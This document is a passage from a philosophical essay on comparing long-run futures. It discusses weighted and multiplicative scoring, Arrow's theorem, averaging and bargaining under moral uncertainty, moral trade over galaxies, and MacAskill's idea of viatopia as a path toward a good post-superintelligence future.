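Other results depend less on the weights. Bliss machines comes first only if wellbeing gets more than about 91 per cent of the weight, and few people other than hedonists would give it that much. The utopia scores higher than Managed humanity on every standard in the table, so it ranks above it whatever the weights are. However, the table leaves out rights and beauty, which in effect gives them no weight.

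### When a weighted sum makes sense

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions for adding scores in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard textbook on decision analysis. With three or more standards, the main condition is that the trade-off between any two must not depend on how well the future scores on the others. For example, if a given gain in stewardship is worth a given loss of wellbeing when lives are full of meaning, it must also be worth that loss when lives have none.

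That condition may well fail here. Someone might accept slightly less pleasure in a future in exchange for better-kept libraries, provided that people there could read the books. If nobody there could understand anything, she might think the libraries weren't worth any loss of pleasure. Moore's organic unities raise the same problem.

Using a weighted sum to rank gambles requires a stronger assumption. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of a future with both happiness and meaning or one with neither. Another gives an even chance of happiness without meaning or meaning without happiness. Each offers a 50 per cent chance of happiness and a 50 per cent chance of meaning, so any weighted sum rates them equally. But many people would prefer the first gamble because they think happiness and meaning are worth more together, and others would prefer the second because it avoids the worst outcome,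 so neither group can use a weighted sum.

### Why a weight needs a range

We can't weight the standards until we know the range of outcomes that each scale covers. It isn't enough to say, as people often do, that dignity matters more than comfort or that all the standards matter equally. Someone choosing a flat may care a great deal about rent, but if the rents of all the flats on her list are within £5 of each other, rent should hardly affect her choice.

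The same is true of futures. Suppose someone discovers that a future with twice the wellbeing of Bliss machines is possible, and extends the wellbeing scale so that this future scores 1. Every wellbeing score in the table then halves. With equal weights, the utopia's lead over the successors grows from about 0.04 to 0.09, even though neither future has changed. Doubling the weight on wellbeing corrects this. The totals become 0.56, 0.53, 0.32 and 0.24, each four-fifths of its original value, so the ranking and relative gaps stay the same.

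A standard's weight measures how much it is worth to go from the bottom of its scale to the top, compared with doing the same on another standard's scale. To find weights, decision analysts might ask someone to imagine a future that does as badly as possible on every standard, and to say which standard she would raise to its maximum first. They then ask how much less raising the next standard would be worth to her. These questions are clear but still very hard to answer about futures, since the top of the wellbeing scale might be a universe of minds unlike any that have ever existed.

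The last column of the table stretches the wellbeing scale linearly to cover the whole reachable cosmos. The utopia uses one star system out of about 10²², so its wellbeing score falls from 0.5 to almost 0, and its total falls to 0.575. The successors keep their 0.95 and come out ahead. No new weight can undo this, because the stretch changed the gaps between futures as well as the unit. The utopia used to get about half as much credit for wellbeing as the successors, and now it gets almost none.

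The old score of 0.5 fits the view that the value of wellbeing levels off, while the new score of nearly 0 fits the linear total view. Choosing where the scales end therefore means taking a side on whether a small, excellent future can be nearly as good as a vast one. Anyone who presents a scoring table has made that choice, even if they don't say where the scales end.

### Multiplying instead of adding

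In a weighted sum, a very high score on one standard can make up for a terrible score on another. Multiplying the scores makes this much harder. With the invented scores, the successors were almost level with the utopia when we added, but they have only about a quarter of its value when we multiply. Their single low score, 0.1 for stewardship, cuts their product by nine-tenths. Bliss machines has the highest possible score for wellbeing, but its product is close to zero.

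The successors' low score for stewardship assumes that humanity is a species and that its end is a great loss. If humanity is instead a civilisation that AI beings can carry on, the successors might score 0.4. They would then beat the utopia whether we multiply the scores (0.24 to 0.22) or add them with equal weights (0.74 to 0.70). So an unresolved question about what humanity is can matter as much as the choice between adding and multiplying.

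One practical advantage of multiplying is that the length of the scale doesn't affect the ranking, since halving every wellbeing score halves every product. But the zero point matters a great deal, because a score of 0 on any standard makes the whole future worth nothing, however well it does on the rest. If the successors let every forest and library decay and scored 0 for stewardship, their galaxies of rich and happy lives would be worth no more than extinction, which is very hard to believe.

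Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest multiplying the scores as one way to model why great futures may be rare. In their example, someone with good health, friends and money but severe depression might have a life closer to the average than to the best. A future of happy, free clones might similarly fall far short because it lacks diversity. These examples show that a serious fault can reduce value more than it would in a weighted sum, but not that complete failure on one standard removes all value, since the depressed person's friendships are still worth something.

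To illustrate the model, they imagine that a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average value of a future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Half of all futures are worth less than 0.01, a quarter are worth more than about 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. A future with 0.9 on every factor is worth 0.59, but if one factor drops to 0.1, it is worth only 0.07.

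These results depend heavily on the factors being unrelated. In practice, a society that reasons well about one moral question is probably more likely to get others right. If the five factors always had the same score, the average value would be 0.17 and about one future in eight would be worth more than 0.5, compared with about one in 1,300 when the factors are unrelated. Ten unrelated factors would give an average of about 0.001, so someone could make the future look worse just by dividing a standard into parts and scoring each part.

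A more basic objection is that the model can't represent futures worse than extinction. If every factor is above 0, so is the product, yet a future of widespread torture could be worse than extinction. Moorhouse says in the discussion thread that he and MacAskill left bad futures out of the series to keep its argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely or unimportant. Allowing negative scores wouldn't fix the model, because two negative numbers multiply to give a positive one. Scores of −0.5 for wellbeing and −0.5 for dignity would multiply to 0.25, so misery and humiliation together would count as good. Multiplication works when only one factor can be negative, as when the average quality of lives is multiplied by their number.

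### Standards as voters

Perhaps we could avoid invented numbers by only ranking the futures by each standard, and then finding a fair way to combine the rankings. The rankings would be like ballots in an election, with one each for wellbeing, meaning, dignity and stewardship. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that elections of this kind face a deep problem. The philosopher Susan Hurley discussed the threat his result poses to people who believe in several values, and Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied it to the criteria scientists use to choose between theories, such as simplicity and accuracy.

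Applied to standards, Arrow's four conditions on a rule for combining rankings are:

1. The rule gives an overall ranking however the standards rank the futures.
2. If every standard ranks one future above another, so does the overall ranking.
3. The overall ranking of two futures depends only on how the standards rank those two.
4. No single standard always gets its way.

Each condition seems reasonable, but Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all four when there are at least three options. Majority voting fails because its rankings can form a cycle. Suppose three plans rank A, B, C on wellbeing, B, C, A on dignity and C, A, B on stewardship. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three standards.

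Giving points for each place fails the third condition. Suppose a future gets 3 points each time it comes first on a standard, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last. With the invented scores, the utopia beats the successors by 9 points to 8. If we take Managed humanity off the list and give 2, 1 and 0 points instead, the two tie at 5 points each. So whether the utopia ranks above the successors depends on whether Managed humanity is on the list.

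Okasha contrasts this with an earlier worry of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought that there were many acceptable ways to balance the criteria for a good theory and no neutral way to choose one. Arrow's result would mean that there is no acceptable way. Kuhn's position would be a much smaller problem for judging futures, because reasonable people could use different weights and still each have a coherent ranking.

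### More than a ranking

Arrow's rules use only the order in which each standard ranks the futures, not how far apart they are. Okasha argues that the most promising way to avoid Arrow's result, which Sen developed for social choice, is to use more information. In the worked example, the successors beat the utopia on wellbeing and meaning but lose to it on dignity and stewardship, so counting each standard as one vote gives a tie. If the sizes of the leads count, the utopia wins, because its leads of 0.2 and 0.7 total 0.9, while the successors' leads of 0.45 and 0.3 total 0.75.

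The calculation assumes that a gap of 0.1 means the same on every standard. Scientists sometimes have such a common measure. For instance, Bayesians compare theories by multiplying how probable each theory was beforehand by how probable it makes the evidence, and both numbers are probabilities. There is no similar measure for comparing an improvement in dignity with an improvement in stewardship.

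The standards may not all be measurable on the same type of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, distinguish three types. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, has a true zero, so one thing can be twice as long as another. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has meaningful differences but an arbitrary zero. An ordinal scale only ranks things. They suggest that pleasure might have a ratio scale, the satisfaction of preferences an interval scale, and the contemplation of beauty only an ordinal one.

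Mixing the scales seems to make the problem worse. The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that if standards fall into groups with no comparisons between them, and the rule meets several conditions much like Arrow's, then one group alone determines the ranking, and the others can't even break ties. One of her conditions is that tiny changes in the scores shouldn't upset the ranking. Dropping it would allow one standard to have strict priority over the rest, but Hedden and Nebel show that the remaining conditions still produce extreme results.

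Hurley's own response was that voters can change their minds, whereas the ranking of two futures by a standard such as dignity can't change unless something about the futures does. Hurley concluded that we don't need a rule that copes with every possible set of rankings. Hedden and Nebel reply that we often don't know how the options compare, so we want a rule that will work whatever we find out. This seems right for the five test futures, whose descriptions leave out facts that would change the verdicts on dignity and rights. Hedden and Nebel also show that a version of the theorem holds when the rankings are fixed, as long as the options are varied enough.

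Hedden and Nebel's own solution is more convincing. Khmelnitskaya assumes that the overall ranking must stay the same whenever we change the numbers in a way that a scale permits. This is sensible when only the unit changes, since measuring a table in half-inches instead of inches doubles the numbers without changing the table's size. But the numbers could also double because the table is twice as long, and then there is no reason to insist that every comparison stays the same. We can't tell the two cases apart from the numbers alone. Hedden and Nebel propose describing each option by actual amounts, such as five kilograms instead of just 5. The condition that causes the trouble then loses most of its appeal.

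This removes one argument that overall rankings are impossible, but it doesn't supply a ranking. Hedden and Nebel don't defend any particular method and doubt that one method suits every case. The wider debate continues. Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga have criticised the comparison between criteria and voters, and Okasha has defended it. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) returns to the question. Arrow's theorem is a good reason not to rely on rankings alone, but it doesn't justify giving up on combining the standards, because we usually know at least roughly whether a difference is large or small.

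### What belongs on the list

Any method of scoring also needs a list of standards. In *Dimensions of value*, Hedden and Muñoz (2023) say that something is a dimension of value if it is a genuine and distinct way of being good or bad, and if improving a thing in that way makes it better overall when all else is equal. The duration of an experience isn't a dimension, because a longer pleasure is better but a longer pain is worse. The same is true of a civilisation's size.

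The definition supports Strong Pareto, the principle that if one future is better than another on some standard and at least as good on all the rest, it is better overall. Ruth Chang objects that improving one thing can spoil the balance. If a life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, she thinks raising its pleasure to 100 might make the life worse by making it lopsided.

Hedden and Muñoz answer that if imbalance is bad, balance is a further dimension, and the new life does worse on it. Another possibility is that more pleasure always makes a life better, but each increase on a standard adds less value than the one before. A balanced life can then still come out ahead. If we add the square roots of the scores instead of the scores themselves, a life with 49 for both pleasure and meaning is worth 14, while a life with 100 for pleasure and 0 for meaning is worth 10.

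Averaging the square roots of the scores is also a reasonable compromise between adding and multiplying them. With the invented scores, the utopia gets 0.83, the successors 0.77, Managed humanity 0.62 and Bliss machines 0.44. This method penalizes futures with uneven scores, but one very low score doesn't cancel out the others.

The same approach helps with things people can have too much of. Kolnai admired people who endure hardship, but nobody thinks more hardship is always better. If hardship matters for its own sake, the dimension to score must be how close people are to the right amount.

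Weights may also seem to shift because something is missing from the list. Hurley imagined a theory that normally aims for the most welfare but gives priority to equality when somebody falls below a minimum. Hedden and Nebel suggest adding the number of people below the minimum as a dimension, so that the weights can stay fixed. This usually seems clearer than changing the weights from case to case, although each added dimension makes it easier to count the same thing twice.

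### Goals without weights

Legislators can also list what matters and leave out the weights. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven goals for Welsh public bodies: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, and with a vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language. Each body must set objectives that maximise its contribution to each goal. Taken literally, this is often impossible, because money spent on one goal can't also be spent on another.

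The Act regulates how public bodies decide much more than what they choose. They must consider long-term needs, try to prevent problems, look at how each objective affects the other goals, work with others and involve the people affected. A Future Generations Commissioner advises them and can review what they do, but can't overrule them.

Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act sets seven goals but provides no way to decide how much weight each should get. This mattered when the Welsh Government had to decide whether to build a motorway around Newport. The road would have relieved congestion on the M4 but crossed the Gwent Levels, an area of protected wetland. The inspector who led the public inquiry recommended building it, while the Future Generations Commissioner opposed it. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road, partly because of its cost and partly because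 he gave the harm to the environment more weight than the inspector had. He and the inspector had the same seven goals and much the same evidence.

The Act has also proved hard to enforce. When campaigners challenged the closure of a secondary school in the Afan Valley, a High Court judge held in 2019 that the Act's main duty was too general and aspirational for them to rely on in court. The Auditor General for Wales reported in 2020 that public bodies could give examples of working differently because of the Act but needed to apply it more consistently. The Act's effect is hard to measure because we can't observe what Wales would have done without it. Drakeford, for example, might have rejected an expensive road anyway.

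Numerical weights would have given the judge something definite to check. But the legislators would have had to decide in 2015 how many minutes of commuters' time a hectare of wetland is worth, and to commit to that figure for cases nobody had yet imagined.

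## Acting when people disagree or are unsure which standard is right

Two legislators might both count a wetland for 30 per cent in a decision, but for different reasons. One is certain that wild places matter for their own sake and thinks they deserve 30 per cent of the total weight. The other thinks there is a 30 per cent probability that wild places matter for their own sake, and a 70 per cent probability that only people's wellbeing does.

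The two legislators' calculations can give the same result, but they have reason to behave differently. The one who is unsure might learn something that changes her mind, so it could be worth delaying the decision while she thinks, whereas the one who is certain that wild places matter gains nothing by waiting for an answer to that question.

### Averaging over moral views

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) recommends treating doubts about morality much like doubts about facts. When values can be compared across moral views, the book recommends multiplying each option's value on each view by the probability that the view is correct, adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the highest total.

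In one example, Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it would be wrong to eat an animal that counts as a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens do. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. It would be strange if she had to settle which it is before she could decide.

It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths couldn't have been otherwise. The thousandth decimal digit of π couldn't have been otherwise either, but a person who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

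Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the method to whole futures. They imagine someone who divides her confidence equally among three utilitarian views, which differ over whether value has limits. On each view extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1:

| Future | No limits | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
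| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The utopia's average is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. (Moorhouse and MacAskill print 54 per cent, slightly more than their figures give.) A guaranteed utopia is then as good as a gamble with a 53 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 47 per cent chance of extinction.

### Every view's numbers can be rescaled

To average the views, we need a normalisation, which is a rule for putting them on one scale. One such rule sets extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view. Although it looks neutral, it assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, and nothing in the views requires this. The numbers for a view only represent how gambles rank on it, and multiplying them all by 1,000 doesn't change the ranking. If we do that to the first view alone,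 the best future averages 334 and the utopia 0.57, so a 0.17 per cent chance of the best future is now enough to match the guaranteed utopia.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options to show how much the choice of rule matters. The safety-focused option gives a 90 per cent chance of the utopia, 5 per cent of the best future and 5 per cent of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of a dystopia. If the dystopia is the worst feasible future, the figures in the table give the safety-focused option an average of 0.53 and the upside-focused option an average of −333. The upside-focused option looks far worse than extinction, almost entirely because of the −10,000 in the last column.

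Another rule compares the views in pairs. Twice as much suffering is twice as bad on both the view without limits and the view with only an upper limit, so the worst future should perhaps score −10,000 on both. That means multiplying the first column by 10,000. The two views with an upper limit score good futures the same way, so their numbers can stay as they are. The safe option now averages 167 and the upside option 1,667. This reverses the order, although the probabilities and the views have not changed.

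Variance normalisation rescales each view's numbers so that they are equally spread out across the possible futures and no view generally has more at stake than another. Under their assumptions, Moorhouse and MacAskill find that this makes the two options almost equally attractive, with the safe one slightly ahead. But the spread depends on how likely we think each future is. If all four futures in the table are equally likely, the upside option scores 0.46 and the safe option 0.35.

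Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the rule that fixes the values of extinction and the best future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under that rule, someone who learned this would have had to cut the influence of the view without limits to less than a billionth of what it had been, just because there was more room for good things. That seems absurd. They find the other two rules more plausible but don't draw a firm conclusion.

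The argument from pairs is appealing where views overlap, but many views don't overlap. On a rights-based view, it is wrong to kill one person to save fifty, while on a utilitarian view it is wrong not to. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord find no intuitive answer to the question of which view has more at stake.

### When one view swamps the rest

Suppose we use the scale from the comparison in pairs, but are 98 per cent sure of the view with both limits and give each of the other two views 1 per cent. On the view with both limits, the safe option is better, by 0.77 to 0.60. If we choose by the average, we still take the upside option, because it is ahead by about 5,500 on the view without limits, which we are 99 per cent sure is false. Even weighted at 1 per cent, that lead comes to 55, far more than the other two views can offset.

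The philosopher Brian Weatherson distrusts arguments of this kind and compares the people who make them to Pascal, who thought that even a small chance of God's existence gave everyone a reason to live as a believer. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that such arguments usually skip a step. Peter Singer, for example, claims that well-off people must give away much of their income. When MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord wrote, about $3,200 could save a child's life. They judge that keeping the money if Singer is right is at least ten times as serious a mistake as giving it away if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times as serious. Someone who thinks Singer has a 10 per cent chance of being right should therefore give, while someone who puts the chance below 1 per cent may not need to.

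This reply works well for charity, where the stakes on the two views differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, but it helps much less with the far future, where the factor can be 10¹⁷ or more. Nobody should be sure enough that a serious moral view is false to offset a factor that large. Variance normalisation avoids the problem in this example because it limits how much any view can have at stake. A defender of the linear total view will answer that more really is at stake on her view, and that the rule hides this.

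### Views that rank without measuring

Some views can't go into a probability-weighted average because they rank options without measuring how much better one is than another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think Kant's ethics is probably one of these views. It ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone, but they doubt it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. A dignity view of this kind might rank Common-sense utopia above Managed humanity, and Managed humanity above Bliss machines, without measuring the gaps.

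Their proposal is to hold something like an election, giving each view votes in proportion to its probability. In their example, Julia is a judge who is very confident that the defendant, Smith, is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, a riot is much less likely. She is unsure about three moral views:

| Probability | Best | Second | Worst |
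| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% (utilitarian) | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| 34% (common sense) | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 31% (deontological) | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

If Julia, a judge, simply follows the most likely view, she convicts an innocent man. The proposed alternative is the Borda Rule. Under each view, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it, multiplied by the view's percentage probability, and these scores are then added up. Conviction gets 70 points, acquittal 96 and a retrial 134. A retrial seems the right answer, since no view ranks it last.

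Because this method awards points by rank, adding or removing an option can change the winner. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord still prefer it to methods that always choose an option that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. In another of their cases, a military commander uses one of those methods and then hears good arguments for a view she had thought unlikely. She raises its probability from a sixteenth to a quarter, and the method then selects a different option that is worse according to that view.

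A more basic objection is that the Borda Rule treats every step in a ranking as the same size, although a view that only ranks options gives the steps no size. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, suggests an alternative called the uncovered set. Roughly, it eliminates an option only when some rival beats it head to head and also does at least as well against everything else. This can leave several options, but it relies less on step sizes that the rankings don't provide.

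Views also differ in the kinds of judgments they make. Tarsney points out in *Vive la Différence?* that some only sort acts into permitted and forbidden, while common-sense morality seems to mix amounts, rough comparisons and prohibitions. To combine such views, we could invent numbers for those that lack them. We could also reduce every view to a ranking, but then a future that is a billion times better counts the same as one that is slightly better. A third option is to combine views of the same type first and then combine the results, which Tarsney tentatively defends as the least bad approach.

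Doing without a shared scale has a further cost. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that following the likeliest view can lead, over a series of choices, to results that are worse in expectation on every view one takes seriously. He finds the same fault in the Borda Rule and variance normalisation. A simple case with three equally likely views and three proposals shows how voting can go wrong:

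| | View A | View B | View C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First proposal | +1 | +1 | −10 |
| Second proposal | −10 | +1 | +1 |
| Third proposal | +1 | −10 | +1 |
| All three | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Each proposal passes by two votes to one, and the result is worse on all three views than doing nothing.

### Parliaments and bargains

Voters who could talk to each other would agree to drop all three proposals. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord build on this idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Someone unsure which moral view is right imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability, and asks what the delegates would agree on. The delegates can bargain as if each motion's chance of passing equalled its share of the vote, so that a majority can't take everything.

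Suppose 60 delegates represent the total view and 40 represent a view based on dignity. They have to decide whether to settle other galaxies and whether to protect digital minds from deletion. The first group values settlement at 10 and avoiding the burden of the protections at 2. The second values the protections at 10 and preventing settlement at 2. If they vote on each question separately, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the delegates, the first group can expect 0.6 × 12, or 7.2, and the second 0.4 × 12, or 4.8. If they agree to settle the galaxies and protect the minds, each group gets 10, so both can see that they do better without comparing one group's points with the other's.

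The delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so somebody has to decide how they bargain. Different agendas would produce different deals, and so would a rule against threats. A person who consults her own moral parliament may therefore end up with the result she already favoured.

In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt replace the imagined debate with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. For each option, we work out how much better it is on each view than what would happen without an agreement, and multiply those gains together. If the views aren't equally likely, we first raise each gain to the power of the view's probability. We choose the option with the largest product.

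For example, settling nearly every galaxy might be worth 10 on the total view and 2 on a view that values wilderness, while a compromise might be worth 6 on the total view and 5 on the wilderness view. If failing to agree would be worth 0 on both views, multiplying each option's two values gives 20 for settlement and 30 for the compromise, so the compromise wins. Multiplying the total view's numbers by 1,000 changes the products to 20,000 and 30,000, and the compromise still wins.

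But if failing to agree were worth 5 on the total view, because some settlement would happen anyway, the gains would be 5 and 2 for near-total settlement and 1 and 5 for the compromise. Multiplying each pair gives 10 and 5, so near-total settlement wins. The result depends on the fallback, and it is hard to see what the fallback should be when the bargaining is between one person's own views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think their bargaining method is less prone to fanaticism than averaging, but they tentatively conclude that averaging is better overall.

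### Trading and dividing the galaxies

When real people bargain, failure to agree has real consequences, and what each person can demand depends on her power, not on how likely she is to be right. Bargaining would be easier if everyone eventually came to the same view, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that they will. People whose values differ slightly may want similar things now but very different things later, just as two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions end up far apart. People now agree that health and wealth are good, but that agreement may not last, because it depends on both being useful for almost any purpose.

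Greater wealth won't necessarily make people more generous either. The same essay puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Billionaires give away roughly $50 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of that income.

The essay presents moral trade as more promising. In moral trade, people make exchanges that improve the world by each party's own standard. Bob might agree to recycle if Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia across the Milky Way, while a minority hold the total view. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each side would get almost everything it wanted. People can also use the same resources to serve different values. If some care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they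 could create beings who are both blissful and wise. If each side values such beings at 90 per cent of the maximum, sharing every galaxy is much better for both than taking half each.

Trade works best when people want different things or places, or differ in their patience or tolerance for risk. Advanced AI could help by finding deals that nobody had noticed and by making unbreakable contracts. Trade does little for people who all want as much of the universe as possible for different and very specific uses. Having similar aims can even make trade harder. If Annie and Bob each want the universe to worship a different god, they have little to offer each other, but either could probably reach a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

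How well trade turns out therefore depends partly on how much people hold beforehand. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand has altruistic aims, such people will make up about one in a hundred of those who always want more resources. If the correct view is linear, its supporters might start with a small share and be unable to trade for much more.

Trade also fails to protect anyone who has nothing to offer. An owner's digital minds can't pay him to treat them well. Forethought suggests that a minority who care about such minds could pay on their behalf, which might prevent much misery cheaply. But if the minds have dignity as a status, the owner is charging for something he already owes them. Dividing the galaxies raises the same problem. It can satisfy two people who want different amounts of wilderness, but someone who thinks slavery is wrong won't accept slavery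 in half the universe because the other half is free.

Threats could undo much of the benefit. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. People with better moral views may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who make them.

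Even a few threats that people carry out could greatly reduce the future's value. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, and 5 per cent of all resources go into inflicting it, the total value falls from 1 to 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45. Forethought thinks preventing such threats is worth large sacrifices, but isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented them. If society can prevent them, it expects compromise to produce a mostly great future unless the correct view is linear. Even then, a few powerful people could refuse to compromise, or a majority could ban the things a minority values most.

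### Viatopia

People who disagree about the best long-run future may still agree on an intermediate goal. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes one such goal, a viatopia, as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He gives the analogy of a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will help.

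MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians aim for an ideal society, but such ideals have repeatedly appalled later generations. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For instance, it doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions. A viatopia would have things that are useful whatever people's goals, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values and be stable enough to last.

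In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a forum version of the essay, MacAskill (2026) adds a precise definition of a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. An outcome includes the society's whole history, so someone can hold that a utopia founded by a dictator falls far short of the best. For people who don't think value comes in amounts, he suggests requiring a very high probability of a near-best future and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

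A society can meet one of these two definitions and fail the other. If it has an even chance of the best future or extinction, its expected value is 0.5, so it meets the first definition and fails the second. The second is much closer to what most people mean by being on track. Untouched cosmos might meet the second definition if later generations could repeal their law and were likely to use that freedom well. Managed humanity couldn't meet it if its people had lost the power to change course and the result was far from the best.

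Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests ways to keep options open. Governments could delay large claims on space, slow the rapid improvement of AI by AI, and put expiry dates on major new laws. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The founders of Intelsat, an international satellite project, began with interim agreements and replaced them with permanent ones nine years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. *Why viatopia is important* reports a related idea of MacAskill's, a global constitutional convention that keeps extending itself as its members find more to consider.

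Commenting on the forum version in January 2026, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. Part of the answer is that peace and knowledge help with so many aims that we needn't know which is right. But MacAskill's list also includes arranging debate so that better arguments win, which that answer doesn't cover. Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments *are* better, and that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well. He also thinks that moral opinions are partly a competition for status, which few people will admit. He thinks solving these problems would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough for everyone to accept. That may be asking too much, since a society can improve its debates without perfecting them. Still,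 a long period of reflection is no advantage if reflection tends to make people's views worse.

Another reader, Simon, asked when a viatopian and a protopian would act differently, given that both want wealth and safety. One example is putting expiry dates on space law, which no urgent problem requires yet. Tristan Katz worried that an attractive vision of life after superintelligence would distract people from the need to delay it. Forethought itself recommends slowing down, so Katz's disagreement with MacAskill seems to be mainly about emphasis.

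### Is keeping options open neutral?

Waiting is worse for some people than for others, depending on what they value, even though much of its appeal is that it seems fair to everyone. A defender of the linear total view loses little if settling other galaxies is delayed. Someone who cares most about people alive today may see them die before slower research produces a cure. Someone who fears that settlers will spread suffering gains time, but waiting also keeps open the option of settlement, which she most wants to rule out.

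Preferring reversible choices also suits some standards better than others. It favours keeping forests, and humanity itself, because nobody could bring them back after replacing them. Someone who supports the total view but is unsure of it therefore has reason to act for a while as Cohen's conservatives would.

Temporary commitments work less well for rights, although MacAskill thinks they are especially suitable for deciding which rights AI systems should have, because nobody knows enough yet. An expiry date on a satellite agreement is harmless, but few people would want one on a ban on slavery. Anyone who believes that digital minds have dignity will want protections that don't lapse every 20 years. We could make such protections easier to extend than to remove, but that would favor people who believe digital minds have dignity over people who deny it.

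Waiting can also make agreement harder. Forethought points out that many people today might settle for a modest share of future wealth, because they value the first few comforts most. Once they are extremely rich, they may care mainly about things they never have enough of, such as owning more galaxies. It could therefore be wise to agree early on how to divide space, even though this closes one option, and leave open what people do with their shares.

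Somebody also has to decide which options stay open, who may speak at the convention and when the period of reflection ends. Forethought warns that the first company or country to control superintelligence may at some point be able to decide what happens to the world next. Even handing power back would be that company's or country's choice. Similarly, an authority strong enough to keep everyone else out of space for fifty years could probably claim space for itself.

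Mathers complained that MacAskill's essay on viatopia doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth. That is a fair criticism of the essay, although *How to Make the Future Better* starts its recommendations with preventing autocracy. It proposes, for example, that several countries share control of superintelligence, or that one country spread control across several companies under strong checks. Such arrangements matter more than setting an expiry date for a temporary authority, because the authority will give up its power on time only if others are still strong enough to force it to.
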